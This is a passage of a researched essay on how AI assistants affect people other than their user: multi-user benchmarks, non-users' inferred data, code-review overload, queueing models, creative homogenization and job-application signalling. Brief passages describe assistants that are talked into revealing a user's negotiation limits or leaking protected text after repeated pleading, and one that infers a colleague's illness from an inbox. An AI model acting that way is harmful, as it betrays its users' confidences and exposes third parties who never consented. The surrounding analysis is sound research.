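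The whole benchmark is simulated, which limits what it can show. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases plausible, with an average rating of 4.18 out of 5, but the simulated people have no grudges, history or reason to care about the result. The benchmark also fixes the ranks and access lists in advance, so it can test whether a model follows rules about whose wishes prevail but not whether those rules are good.

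### People who are only recorded or mentioned

Everyone in Muses-Bench at least talks to the assistant. The review by Chen and colleagues also covers people who don't. From its 58 studies it extracts 118 "risk instances," each a traceable case in which an assistant organized around one user comes to involve somebody else and puts someone at risk. It finds five pathways by which this happens:

- Several people use one assistant, perhaps through a shared account.
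- One user's assistant deals with other people or with their assistants.
- Users with separate accounts rely on the same hidden machinery, such as a common memory store.
- The assistant finds information about a non-user in its user's messages or files.
- A microphone or camera picks up a non-user nearby.

The review sorts the risks into five domains. "Conceptual" risks are those that a study's authors argued for without demonstrating them.

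| Domain | Instances | Conceptual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion about who is speaking, or when to speak | 20 | 3 | A bystander's remark changes the user's request |
| Information crossing from one person to another | 52 | 16 | A voice assistant repeats one user's secret to the next |
| Failed coordination | 17 | 2 | A group's itinerary ignores one traveler's wishes |
| Confusion about authority and resources | 21 | 3 | The other side in a negotiation talks the assistant into revealing its user's limits |
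| Social disruption | 8 | 0 | People sharing an account read each other's histories |

The last domain shows that an assistant can affect a relationship without making an error. Chen and colleagues describe people with shared accounts who edited their prompts, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because they expected the other users to look. Someone's private questions about a disagreement could later be used against them in it, even if the assistant had answered each question well.

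Non-users are a minority in this literature. The review counts 123 cases of a person's involvement, of which only 23 are indirect, 15 through sensing and eight through stored information. Involvement through stored information is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. A manager who lets an assistant read her inbox consents on behalf of everyone who has written to her. Suppose one colleague has declined several morning meetings, mentioned a clinic in passing and asked about sick leave. The assistant could combine these details and infer an illness that no single message reveals, and the colleague may not know that the manager has an assistant.

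Researchers have tested some protections for people in this position. Audio systems can filter out voices other than the owner's. One headset system crops its video frames to hide the surroundings, but it asks only the wearer to confirm before sending them to an outside server. Guidance for wearable devices similarly tends to rely on the wearer to warn people nearby. More automatic protection has a drawback, since a device must detect people who enter the room before it can adjust to them. Chen and colleagues found tested responses for only 32 of the 118 risks, untested proposals for another 70, and nothing for the remaining 16.

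The evidence is still preliminary. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints, and 24 of the 118 risks were conceptual. Two-thirds of the conceptual risks concern information crossing between people, so this domain, the largest, is also among the least tested. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so its counts don't measure how common the risks are or whether shared assistants do more harm than good. Muses-Bench and *MuPPET* are among the 58 studies, so the review does not independently confirm their findings.

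### The repair by added users and permissions

An engineer might reply that these failures come from asking a language model to enforce rules that ordinary software should enforce. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, make the strongest case for this reply. Their system surrounds the model with a program that works in four steps:

1. It looks up what each user may see, using rules the organization has declared.
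2. It works out whose goals are binding and how to treat each request.
3. It calls the model separately for each user, with only that user's context, so that nobody can slip instructions into a colleague's conversation.
4. It scans each reply for protected text that the recipient may not see, and replaces any offending reply with a refusal.

Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models, without retraining any of them, on the instruction and access scenarios from Muses-Bench. Its privacy score was 1.000 in every condition. With a DeepSeek model, the share of authorized users who got what they asked for in the longest conversations rose from 0.597 to 0.989. With a GPT model, accuracy when users conflicted rose from 0.309 to 0.781.

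The perfect score overstates the protection, because the filter and the score both check for the same listed text. If the protected item is a salary of "$184,000," a reply that says "just under 185 thousand" passes both. Without the filter, the four models scored between 0.932 and 0.998. Still, exact matching is a reasonable way to protect passwords and account numbers, and a fixed check still works after ten rounds of pleading, when some models fail.

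This repair handles the assumption of a single source of instructions well, because software can distinguish the engineer from the manager, keep their files separate and apply different rules to each. It does less about the other two assumptions. Someone still has to supply the weights for the sum, and the sum still leaves out people who only receive the finished work. Evaluation also still covers only the exchange, since the instruction test checks a reply's format, wording, length and punctuation.

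A defender could point out that companies already decide who approves what, and that an assistant that follows those decisions is no worse than a conscientious employee who does. This is a good answer to the worry about how much weight to give each person inside an organization, where the manager and the engineer have both accepted jobs with rules about who decides.

Access rules work less well for non-users, who may never have agreed to them. An access list protects only the secrets somebody has listed, and nobody has listed the colleague's illness, because it has only been inferred from her messages. A company should probably add a rule against drawing medical conclusions about staff, but it would be acting on its own idea of what the colleague wants, much as a rater does in preference training.

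### Ranking people by seniority

Many rules about authority come down to rank. In *Harness-MU*, a user's weight rises with seniority, and the core goals of the highest-ranking users are binding. In conflicts, accuracy averaged over users stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Fan and colleagues explain that the system often has to reject requests from lower-ranking users, as its designers intended. Without another rule, an intern who asks for a delay because she has found a security flaw would lose to an executive who wants to announce the product today. Muses-Bench has such a rule in one test, where the company's overall objective also counts, but its instruction-following test resolves conflicts by rank alone.

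Yang and colleagues themselves warn that encoding seniority alone could reinforce unequal power in organizations, and they call the fixed ranking a benchmark setting.

One could reply that the assistant did not create the hierarchy, and that an employee who ignored the chief executive to please an intern would soon lose their job. Leaving out the ranking also might not make the assistant neutral. Yang and colleagues ran a version of the test in which they gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority follows ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly defers to impressive titles even when instructed to use a different ranking. A written ranking at least lets people see whom the system favors.

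But human hierarchies leave room for appeal. An intern can talk to the executive in the corridor or persuade a manager to take up her case, and a good executive will change his mind about the announcement. If a program settles the conflict before he hears of it, she loses that chance. Rank is also a poor guide to many questions an assistant has to settle, such as who may read a medical note.

The benchmark shows that designers have alternatives. In its access scenario, each confidential item has its own access list, regardless of rank, so a personnel director can see salaries that a more senior executive cannot. When authority followed task ownership instead of titles, the other three models did just as well as before. The objection therefore counts heavily against seniority as a default, but not against rules of authority in general. Yang and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit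 policy about ownership, delegation and consent, and letting users contest the assistant's decisions. That would give the intern a way to object, but not the colleague in the manager's inbox, who is not a user and may never learn that a decision was made.

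## Costs that fall on people who receive the work

The colleague whose illness an assistant infers from a manager's inbox is an unusual case. An assistant more often affects people who don't use it by helping to write something they receive. These effects can be good, as when a clear summary saves its readers time. Critics of the dyadic framing worry about the bad ones because feedback about them rarely reaches the model.

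Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and it writes 400 lines. She runs the program, sees that the bug is gone and accepts the code, which ends the exchange. If the company that makes the assistant collects such reactions, her acceptance counts in the assistant's favor. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the team's shared code. A reviewer spends an hour working out that 40 lines would have been enough. The next year, a maintainer changes one of the 360 unnecessary lines and breaks the billing page. The reviewer may complain to the programmer, and the maintainer may not even know that she used an assistant, but neither gives the model feedback.

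This skews an assistant's work only if some features of the output, such as length or unstated guesses, burden the recipient more than the sender, and that burden stays with the recipient. For example, if a code reviewer sent back every needlessly long change, the programmer would soon start asking the assistant for shorter code.

### Workslop

In 2025 BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and researchers at Stanford popularized the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to supply the substance. In their survey of 1,150 workers in the United States, 40 percent said they had received some in the past month. Recipients estimated that dealing with each instance took them nearly two hours.

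The survey used recipients' own reports, which few studies do. But recipients had to guess which work came from an AI tool and remember how long it took to sort out, and someone annoyed by a bad memo may well be too quick to attribute it to AI and overestimate the time it took. People also sent vague memos before AI, so some of those two hours would have been lost anyway. Recipients may not notice when AI has made a colleague's work easier to read. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in workplace problems that coaching might solve. The 40 percent figure is reasonable evidence that the experience is common, but the survey can't show whether AI takes more of recipients' time than it saves.

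### What happened to code review

Software teams keep much better records of who passes work to whom. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active programmer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

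The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the company also had more people writing code. The number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
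| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that went through without any human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number without human review grew about ninefold.

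Reviewers therefore absorbed only part of the extra work. AI tools did some of the rest, and some may have passed to whoever maintains the code. The early signs for maintainers are fairly reassuring. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat," drifted from 91 to 85 percent, and merging is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers approve so much without comment. They acknowledge that these measures miss defects that surface later and code that is merely hard to maintain.

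The company did not assign AI tools at random, and it adopted them with unusual enthusiasm and no limit on spending. The doubling of the review load is a simple count that doesn't depend on the researchers' statistical model, but it comes from one company with an ambitious target. That target measured only one stage of the work, as did the cuttermen's pay for yards of coal.

Open-source projects show light review too. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI, and about 60 percent of closed ones, received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Some of these projects may have had nobody else available to review. Where there were reviewers, they put almost no work into the changes, so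 a survey of their workloads would have missed the problem.

### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 programmers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 randomly sampled programmers at the company. Those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived compared reviewing before and after.

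| Reviewer's experience | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The author should have caught the problems | 35% | 28% |
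| The author seemed not to respect the reviewer's time | 22% | 31% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one about problems the author should have caught.

The last row shows a benefit to recipients, probably because assistants now write the descriptions. This is compatible with the complaints about poorly explained changes, because a full description doesn't help much when the author can't answer a question about it. When one interviewee asked authors why they had done something a certain way, they said the AI had done it and they had left it like that. Another used to read a trusted colleague's code quickly and now felt he had to check everything "as if an intern has written the code." AI assistance had made an author's reputation a less reliable guide to the quality of the code, so reviewers had more to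 do even when the code was good.

Interviewees complained of authors who ignored comments and wasted their time, but survey respondents reported less of both than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads encounter careless authors more often. If so, the burden falls mostly on a few senior reviewers, and an average over all employees will understate it.

The survey's response rate was 9 percent, and each comparison question had only about 240 to 320 answers. People who resent reviewing may have been more likely to respond. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, though a vendor has little obvious reason to exaggerate this kind of problem.

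Giving reviewers AI assistants of their own has not eliminated their overload. Among respondents, 82 percent had used AI for review. Of those who rated its effects, 78 percent said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder. This correlation doesn't show that the tools are ineffective, because the interviews suggest that overload leads people to use them.

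### Pressure on colleagues who receive nothing

Studies of other technical workers find plenty of hidden work, but much of it falls on the person using the assistant. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who used generative AI daily for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*. The interviewees spent a lot of time rewriting prompts and testing the results, but their organizations tended to notice only how quickly they finished. This work resembles the checking that Kenyan and Nigerian professionals did before sending drafts to clients, and it does little to support the critics' argument.

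One finding does concern other people. Some teams could not use AI for privacy or security reasons, and participants said these teams now looked slow beside those that could. This comparison can hurt colleagues even if they never receive an AI-written document. But all 14 participants used AI, so their account of teams without it is secondhand.

*From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 442 software professionals. Adopting AI was associated with more burnout, through heavier workloads and more pressure from the organization. The association was weaker when people had autonomy and time to learn the tools. The measure of pressure included whether people had to use AI because their co-workers relied on its output. The survey was conducted at one point in time, so it can't establish that AI caused the burnout. It also doesn't separate the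 strain of using an assistant from the strain of receiving what other people's assistants produce.

### More code, few more releases

If human reviewers are holding up the extra code, published software should increase less than the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With the effects of successive tools combined, programmers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose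 overall, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages of work that people still do. In their model of software production, the figures fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could make up for a shortage of the other. Because 0.25 is close to zero, extra code adds little without more human effort to deal with it.

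This is only indirect evidence about recipients, since nobody measured their time. Releases may also contain more than they used to, and many GitHub projects never needed releases. The app figures could equally mean that the new apps were poor or that people have not found them yet. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which colleagues usually have to review. It shows that the gains shrink before they reach the public, and overloaded reviewers are one plausible reason.

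### Why faster tasks can mean longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show with a mathematical model how AI can reduce the average work per task and still make everyone wait longer. Tasks arrive at random, and a team with limited attention deals with them one at a time. The average wait before the team starts on a task is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\, q}{2C\,(C - \lambda m)}$$

- $\lambda$ is the average number of tasks that arrive per hour.
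- $C$ is the team's capacity, in hours of attention it can supply per hour.
- $m$ is the average human time a task takes, including any later repairs.
- $q$ is the average of the square of that time.

The formula, which queueing theorists have known for decades, applies only when $\lambda m$ is below $C$. Otherwise work arrives at least as fast as the team can do it, and the queue grows without limit. Because the formula squares task length, a ten-hour task adds a hundred times as much to $q$ as a one-hour task. More people arrive during the longer task, and each of them waits longer.

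Take a team with capacity 1 that receives one task every two hours on average, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. By hand, a task takes an hour on average, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.25. That is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and it makes $q$ equal to 1.25. The average wait is

$$W_{\text{manual}} = \frac{0.5 \times 1.25}{2 \times (1 - 0.5)} = 0.625 \text{ hours},$$

or about 38 minutes.

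Now an AI assistant drafts everything. A human reviews each draft in 0.3 hours, but in 5 percent of cases an error slips through and later takes ten hours to repair. The average human time per task falls to 0.3 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8 hours. However, $q$ rises to 0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 10.3², which is 5.39, and so

$$W_{\text{AI}} = \frac{0.5 \times 5.39}{2 \times (1 - 0.4)} \approx 2.25 \text{ hours},$$

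or about 135 minutes. The team does 20 percent less work per task, and the average task waits more than three times as long.

The result depends heavily on how the repairs are distributed and on who does them.

| How the team handles tasks | Its average time per task | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 minutes | 38 minutes |
| AI drafts, 5% need a 10-hour repair | 48 minutes | 135 minutes |
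| AI drafts, 25% need a 2-hour repair | 48 minutes | 35 minutes |
| AI drafts, 5% need a 10-hour repair by another team | 18 minutes | under 2 minutes |

An assistant that makes frequent, small mistakes can delay the queue less than one that makes rare, large ones, even if both create the same total repair work.

The last row matters most for the critique. If another team does the repairs, the first team's records show a great success, with less than a third of the work per task and almost no waiting. The other team receives an average of 15 minutes of repair work every hour, and no one may ever trace that work to the assistant. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look artificially cheap wherever its errors fall outside the workflow an organization measures.

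### When AI shortens the queue

The same model gives several conditions under which AI helps. The first is a busy team. Write $\tau_H$ and $q_H$ for the average time and average squared time of manual tasks, and $\tau_A$ and $q_A$ for those of AI-assisted tasks. The two waits are equal when tasks arrive at the rate

$$\lambda^* = \frac{C\,(q_H - q_A)}{q_H \tau_A - q_A \tau_H}$$

which is about 0.94 an hour in the worked case. Above that rate AI gives the shorter wait, because a team so close to its limit benefits more from any reduction in its average work than it loses from the occasional disaster. By then the average task waits more than ten hours either way. Once tasks arrive at one an hour, the manual team can't keep up at all, while the AI-assisted team can cope with anything below 1.25.

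At the original rate of one task every two hours, AI also shortens the wait if fewer than about 1.7 percent of tasks need the ten-hour repair. A better model or reviewer could make errors that rare, so the worked case is no reason to expect AI to lengthen queues forever.

Better review is harder to get when the queue is long, though. Bartolucci and Vivo work out when a reviewer should bother to check a draft at all. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds

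$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue, $\kappa$ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and $K$ is the loss if an error gets through. A longer queue raises $\theta$ and with it the threshold. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent. A sensible reviewer would then pass drafts that had nearly a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

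The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted fit this account, although their data cannot show whether reviewers chose safer changes to approve silently. The threshold also depends on whose losses $K$ includes. A reviewer who ignores the trouble a change may give its maintainer next year will set $K$ too low and check less than the organization would want.

The model is theoretical and uses no workplace data. It treats all tasks as equally suitable for AI and all reviewers as one pool of attention. Real workplaces can send routine tasks to an AI assistant and keep the difficult ones for people, which would make AI look better than it does in the model. Tasks also tend to arrive in bursts, which would make waits longer.

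### Bad management or misalignment?

A skeptic could accept all these figures but attribute them to bad management, since the assistant wrote the code its user asked for. A company that rewards merged pull requests but sets aside no time for review will get many pull requests and little review, whatever tools it buys.

One interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said they had to merge three pull requests a week, and another said that leaders did not factor review time into anything. Asked to choose the two most helpful remedies from a list, 27 percent of survey respondents picked expecting authors to review their own work first, and 26 percent picked giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Demirer blames workflows that date from before AI, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that outsourcing, delegation to junior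 staff or a bad checklist can produce the same long waits.

In the worked case, a manager could remove the delay without changing the assistant. The formula describes a team that finishes each task, including any ten-hour repair, before starting the next. If the team instead divided its attention equally among all open tasks, the average time from arrival to completion would depend only on the average work per task, which is a standard result in queueing theory. That average would be 80 minutes for AI-assisted tasks and 120 for manual ones. No real team would do this well, because people lose time when they switch between tasks, but letting short jobs interrupt long repairs would still bring much of the improvement.

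The objection is most convincing when applied to the volume of work. An assistant can't decide how many changes a company should make in a week, and calling it misaligned because its users produce a lot would make the term too broad.

The critique is less convincing about what each change contains. One interviewee complained that language models tend to add code for needs that may never arise. When he asked the code's authors whether they had meant to include it, they often said no, but someone would have had to maintain it. Two assistants used at the same badly run company could differ in this habit, and the one that added less code would spare its users' colleagues some work. Preference training could encourage the habit if raters mistake extra code for thoroughness.

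The survey of remedies can't show how much of the problem is due to management, because it offered respondents only changes to how people work, not a better model. A fair test would give similar teams in one company assistants that differed only in how much they wrote, and then time the reviewers. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases on output, but couldn't because each release coincided with a steep rise in use.

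Even a perfect experiment would not settle whether the reviewer's wishes count. The critics can reasonably say that a problem the assistant creates is still relevant to judging it, even if a manager could fix the problem, just as brakes are still faulty even if a careful driver can avoid a crash. But if a company could easily fix the problem by changing a target, it would be odd to wait for a new model.

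### Getting recipients' judgments back to the model

Code review is a favorable case for feedback, because reviewers write down what they dislike and can refuse to approve a change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25 percent of those asked said they or their colleagues fed human comments back into the instructions for AI review tools. One interviewee's team wanted people to use the same instructions when writing code, so a reviewer's complaint could in principle improve the next draft before anyone read it.

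Giving an assistant instructions doesn't require any training, but somebody has to maintain them. Without them, a reviewer may explain a problem to an author who passes the explanation to an assistant, and the assistant won't have it next time. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later.

A developer could go further and let recipients compare outputs in preference training. For example, a GP, rather than the hospital doctor, could choose between two drafts of a discharge summary. The mathematics would stay the same, but a GP would probably reject a draft that left out why the hospital had stopped ramipril. But recipients have biases too. A GP who wants every detail ignores the time a tired doctor spends checking them, and a reviewer may prefer small changes to useful ones.

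It would be cheaper to learn from records that companies already keep, such as which pull requests reviewers approved. Figures from He and colleagues show why this could go wrong. When reviewers approve about half of all pull requests without comment, a model that learned from approvals would learn partly from people who had barely looked. It would also learn from other models if it counted the verdicts of AI reviewers. Overload therefore makes reviews worse and approvals less informative, especially at the companies where recipients have the most to complain about.

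Recipients' time may be a better guide than their approval. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend that organizations track how long people spend reviewing each task after handover, whether it comes back, and who fixes it. An assistant's developer usually can't see any of this, because it happens in the customer's systems after the exchange ends. The customer would have to collect the records and agree to share them, and its employees might reasonably object to having their reading timed.

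## Group effects that no single exchange shows

Some effects have no particular recipient, so they would not show up in the records even if a company timed every reader and sent the results to the assistant's developer. Suppose a hundred people apply for jobs at one company, and an assistant polishes every cover letter. No letter wastes much of anyone's time, and every applicant is pleased with hers, but the employer can no longer use the letters to choose among the applicants.

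This is a collective effect. A rater could read all hundred exchanges one by one and approve each of them. Researchers have studied three ways in which such effects arise:

- Spillover: using an assistant changes how people later talk and think with each other.
- Similarity: many users of similar models produce similar work.
- Competition: each user's gain cancels another's.

### Spillover into conversations between people

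People who work on the same task end up using the same words even without an assistant, so it is hard to show that an assistant has changed how they talk. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomized experiments designed to separate the assistant's influence from this convergence.

In one experiment, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. ChatGPT had hidden instructions to suggest either warm, sympathetic replies or formal ones. Each person then spent about five minutes discussing the task face to face with an experimenter, who did not know which version that person had used.

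The researchers counted how many of the assistant's words each person reused in each remark. They then compared the same remarks with the words the assistant had shown to a randomly chosen person in the other group. Because both people had worked on the same complaints, this comparison shows how much overlap to expect from the task alone. For example, "please" was common in both versions, so reusing it doesn't show that the assistant's style influenced anyone. "Sorry" appeared in the assistant's text for 35 people in the warm group and only three in the formal group, so reusing it suggests that the style did have an influence.

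People reused an average of 3.00 words per remark from their own assistant and 2.79 from the other version (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one word in every five remarks. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

The other experiment put 69 people into 20 teams, which spent 40 minutes on a video call working out which treasure chests in a puzzle were cursed. A voice assistant played prerecorded messages at fixed intervals. It sounded either human or robotic, and its hints were either helpful or useless, with five teams for each combination. If a team switched from "diamonds" to "gems" just after the voice said "gems," while its words for other things stayed the same, the voice was probably the cause. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared how a team's words changed for things the voice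 had just mentioned with how they changed over the same period for things it had not.

The teams' use of the voice's terms for the main objects in the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points overall, and by 15 points when the voice was helpful and sounded human. It hardly changed when the voice was useless and robotic. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, with an estimated effect of 0.35 (p < 0.001).

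The results on shared thinking are less secure. A survey of how far team members agreed on strategy found differences among the four conditions. But the reported test statistic, F(3,65) = 5.5, implies a p-value of about 0.002, not the 0.041 that the paper gives. The test also treats the 69 people as independent, though they worked in teams. Judging by the pronouns people used, the teams whose assistant was useless and had a robotic voice appeared the most cohesive, perhaps because they united against it.

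The two experiments show that an assistant's wording can outlast the exchange and enter conversations with other people. Neither tests the case that matters most to the critics, in which one person uses an assistant and colleagues who have never used it begin to talk differently. The listener in the customer-service experiment was an interviewer rather than a colleague, and in the puzzle experiment the whole team heard the voice.

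Whether this is harmful depends on the words. Shared terms save a team effort, and Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect. But they argue that nobody can check everything a language model might say, the way someone can check a sheet before handing it out. If an assistant's loose use of "finished" spread through the manager's team, her colleagues would understand each other's reports more easily, but they might lose their word for work that has passed review.

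### Similar work from similar models

The best-known early evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike comes from an online experiment on short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with this help more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more like each other than those written alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer does better with AI while writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

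Later reviews support the finding, though they have weaknesses. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that working with AI reduces the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), but it combined only six effect sizes. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas and found less diversity with AI in all 32 comparisons. The differences ranged from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

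Using different companies' models may not make responses much more varied. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave similar responses to the same creative tasks.

The early experiments may exaggerate the loss of diversity, however, because many of them gave people little chance to work back and forth with the AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports a preregistered study that allowed more interaction. People gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

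Preference training probably contributes to this loss of diversity. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), Padmakumar and He found that people wrote less diverse essays with preference-trained models than with the untuned versions. *Seeing the Hivemind* cites Zhang and colleagues, who argue that this training favors familiar responses and suppresses unusual ones.

The training formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that before training, a model asked for a story idea suggests each of ten plots equally often. Raters choose one plot over any of the others 73 percent of the time, which puts its score one point ahead. Training multiplies each plot's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ before rescaling, so if the penalty setting $\beta$ is 0.25, the favorite's new probability is

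$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 9} \approx 0.86$$

The chance that two writers receive the same plot rises from 10 percent to about 74 percent. Each writer is more likely to get the plot that most raters prefer, so each exchange looks like an improvement. The plot's score does not depend on how many other writers have received it. The value of $\beta$ is illustrative, and a higher one would preserve more variety.

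Sameness isn't always bad, since ten people who ask the same question about tax law should get the same answer. It may also be less of a problem in some kinds of research. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), which examines agents that carry out whole empirical studies, describes them in its subtitle as "Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent." Agreement among studies is welcome when they are right, but it can also mean that they share a mistake. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one model and therefore make related errors. If ten employers used a model that misread a foreign qualification, all ten would reject an applicant who held it, but each employer's records would show only one ordinary rejection.

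### A hundred polished letters

Hiring depends heavily on what applicants write because wages alone do not match people to jobs. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* explains that firms have to sort through the candidates, sometimes 250 or more, rather than just lower the salary until only one person applies.

An employer might have 100 applicants, 20 of them strong, for 10 posts. Without AI, 16 of the strong applicants and 16 of the other 80 write letters tailored to the job. The employer has no other way to tell applicants apart, so it picks 10 at random from the 32 who do.

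An applicant who has written a dull letter has no chance. If she alone asks an assistant to polish it, hers becomes one of 33 good letters, and her chance rises to 30 percent. The assistant has served her well. But if all 100 applicants do the same, the employer has to pick among them at random.

| | Nobody uses an assistant | Everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for a strong applicant | 25% | 10% |
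| Chance for another applicant | 6.25% | 10% |
| Average chance | 10% | 10% |
| Strong applicants hired, on average | 5 | 2 |

The average applicant's chance cannot change, because there are still 10 posts for 100 applicants. The employer loses information, and strong applicants lose their advantage. Nobody can safely opt out, because anyone who sends a dull letter among 99 polished ones has no chance.

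Some of the gains are fair. Four strong applicants write dull letters, and polishing raises their chance from zero to 10 percent. If the job doesn't involve writing, dull letters were a poor reason to reject them.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies a real market of this kind, Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well the freelancer had tailored it to the job.

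| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Success rate per application, relative to the earlier period | 1 | 0.45 |

In the "after" column, the scores and price cuts cover March 2024 onward, and the other figures cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Proposals that freelancers wrote with the site's own AI tool scored much higher, averaging 11.88.

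Tailored proposals had been useful to employers because they took effort. Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After its release, the time a freelancer spent still predicted a good result, but tailoring no longer did. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the ones that took longer were less tailored. Employers see the text but not the time spent, so they had lost a useful clue about who would do the job well.

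Unlike in the example, the average application here became less than half as likely to succeed, because the number of applications per job more than doubled. Galdin and Silbert do not show that AI caused all of this. The share of applicants who had never won a job on the site also rose, from 71 to 84 percent.

In their simulation of a market where proposals give employers no information, employers hire freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fall by 5 percent. Freelancers' total gains from the market fall by 4 percent, even though writing proposals now takes them no effort. Employers' gains rise by less than 1 percent, because they pay less for weaker workers. The result depends partly on the estimate that able freelancers tend to have higher costs, which makes it hard for them to compete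 on price.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined what happened when the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare freelancers with and without access, using more than 5 million cover letters. Access made letters somewhat more tailored. It also seemed to raise a freelancer's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 percent, though this estimate was not robust.

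Across the market, the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back fell by 52 percent. It fell whether or not freelancers used the tool to write the letter. A freelancer who had never used AI and tailored every letter by hand therefore benefited less from doing so because of what other people were doing. No one could have discovered this by examining her work or anyone else's exchange with the tool.

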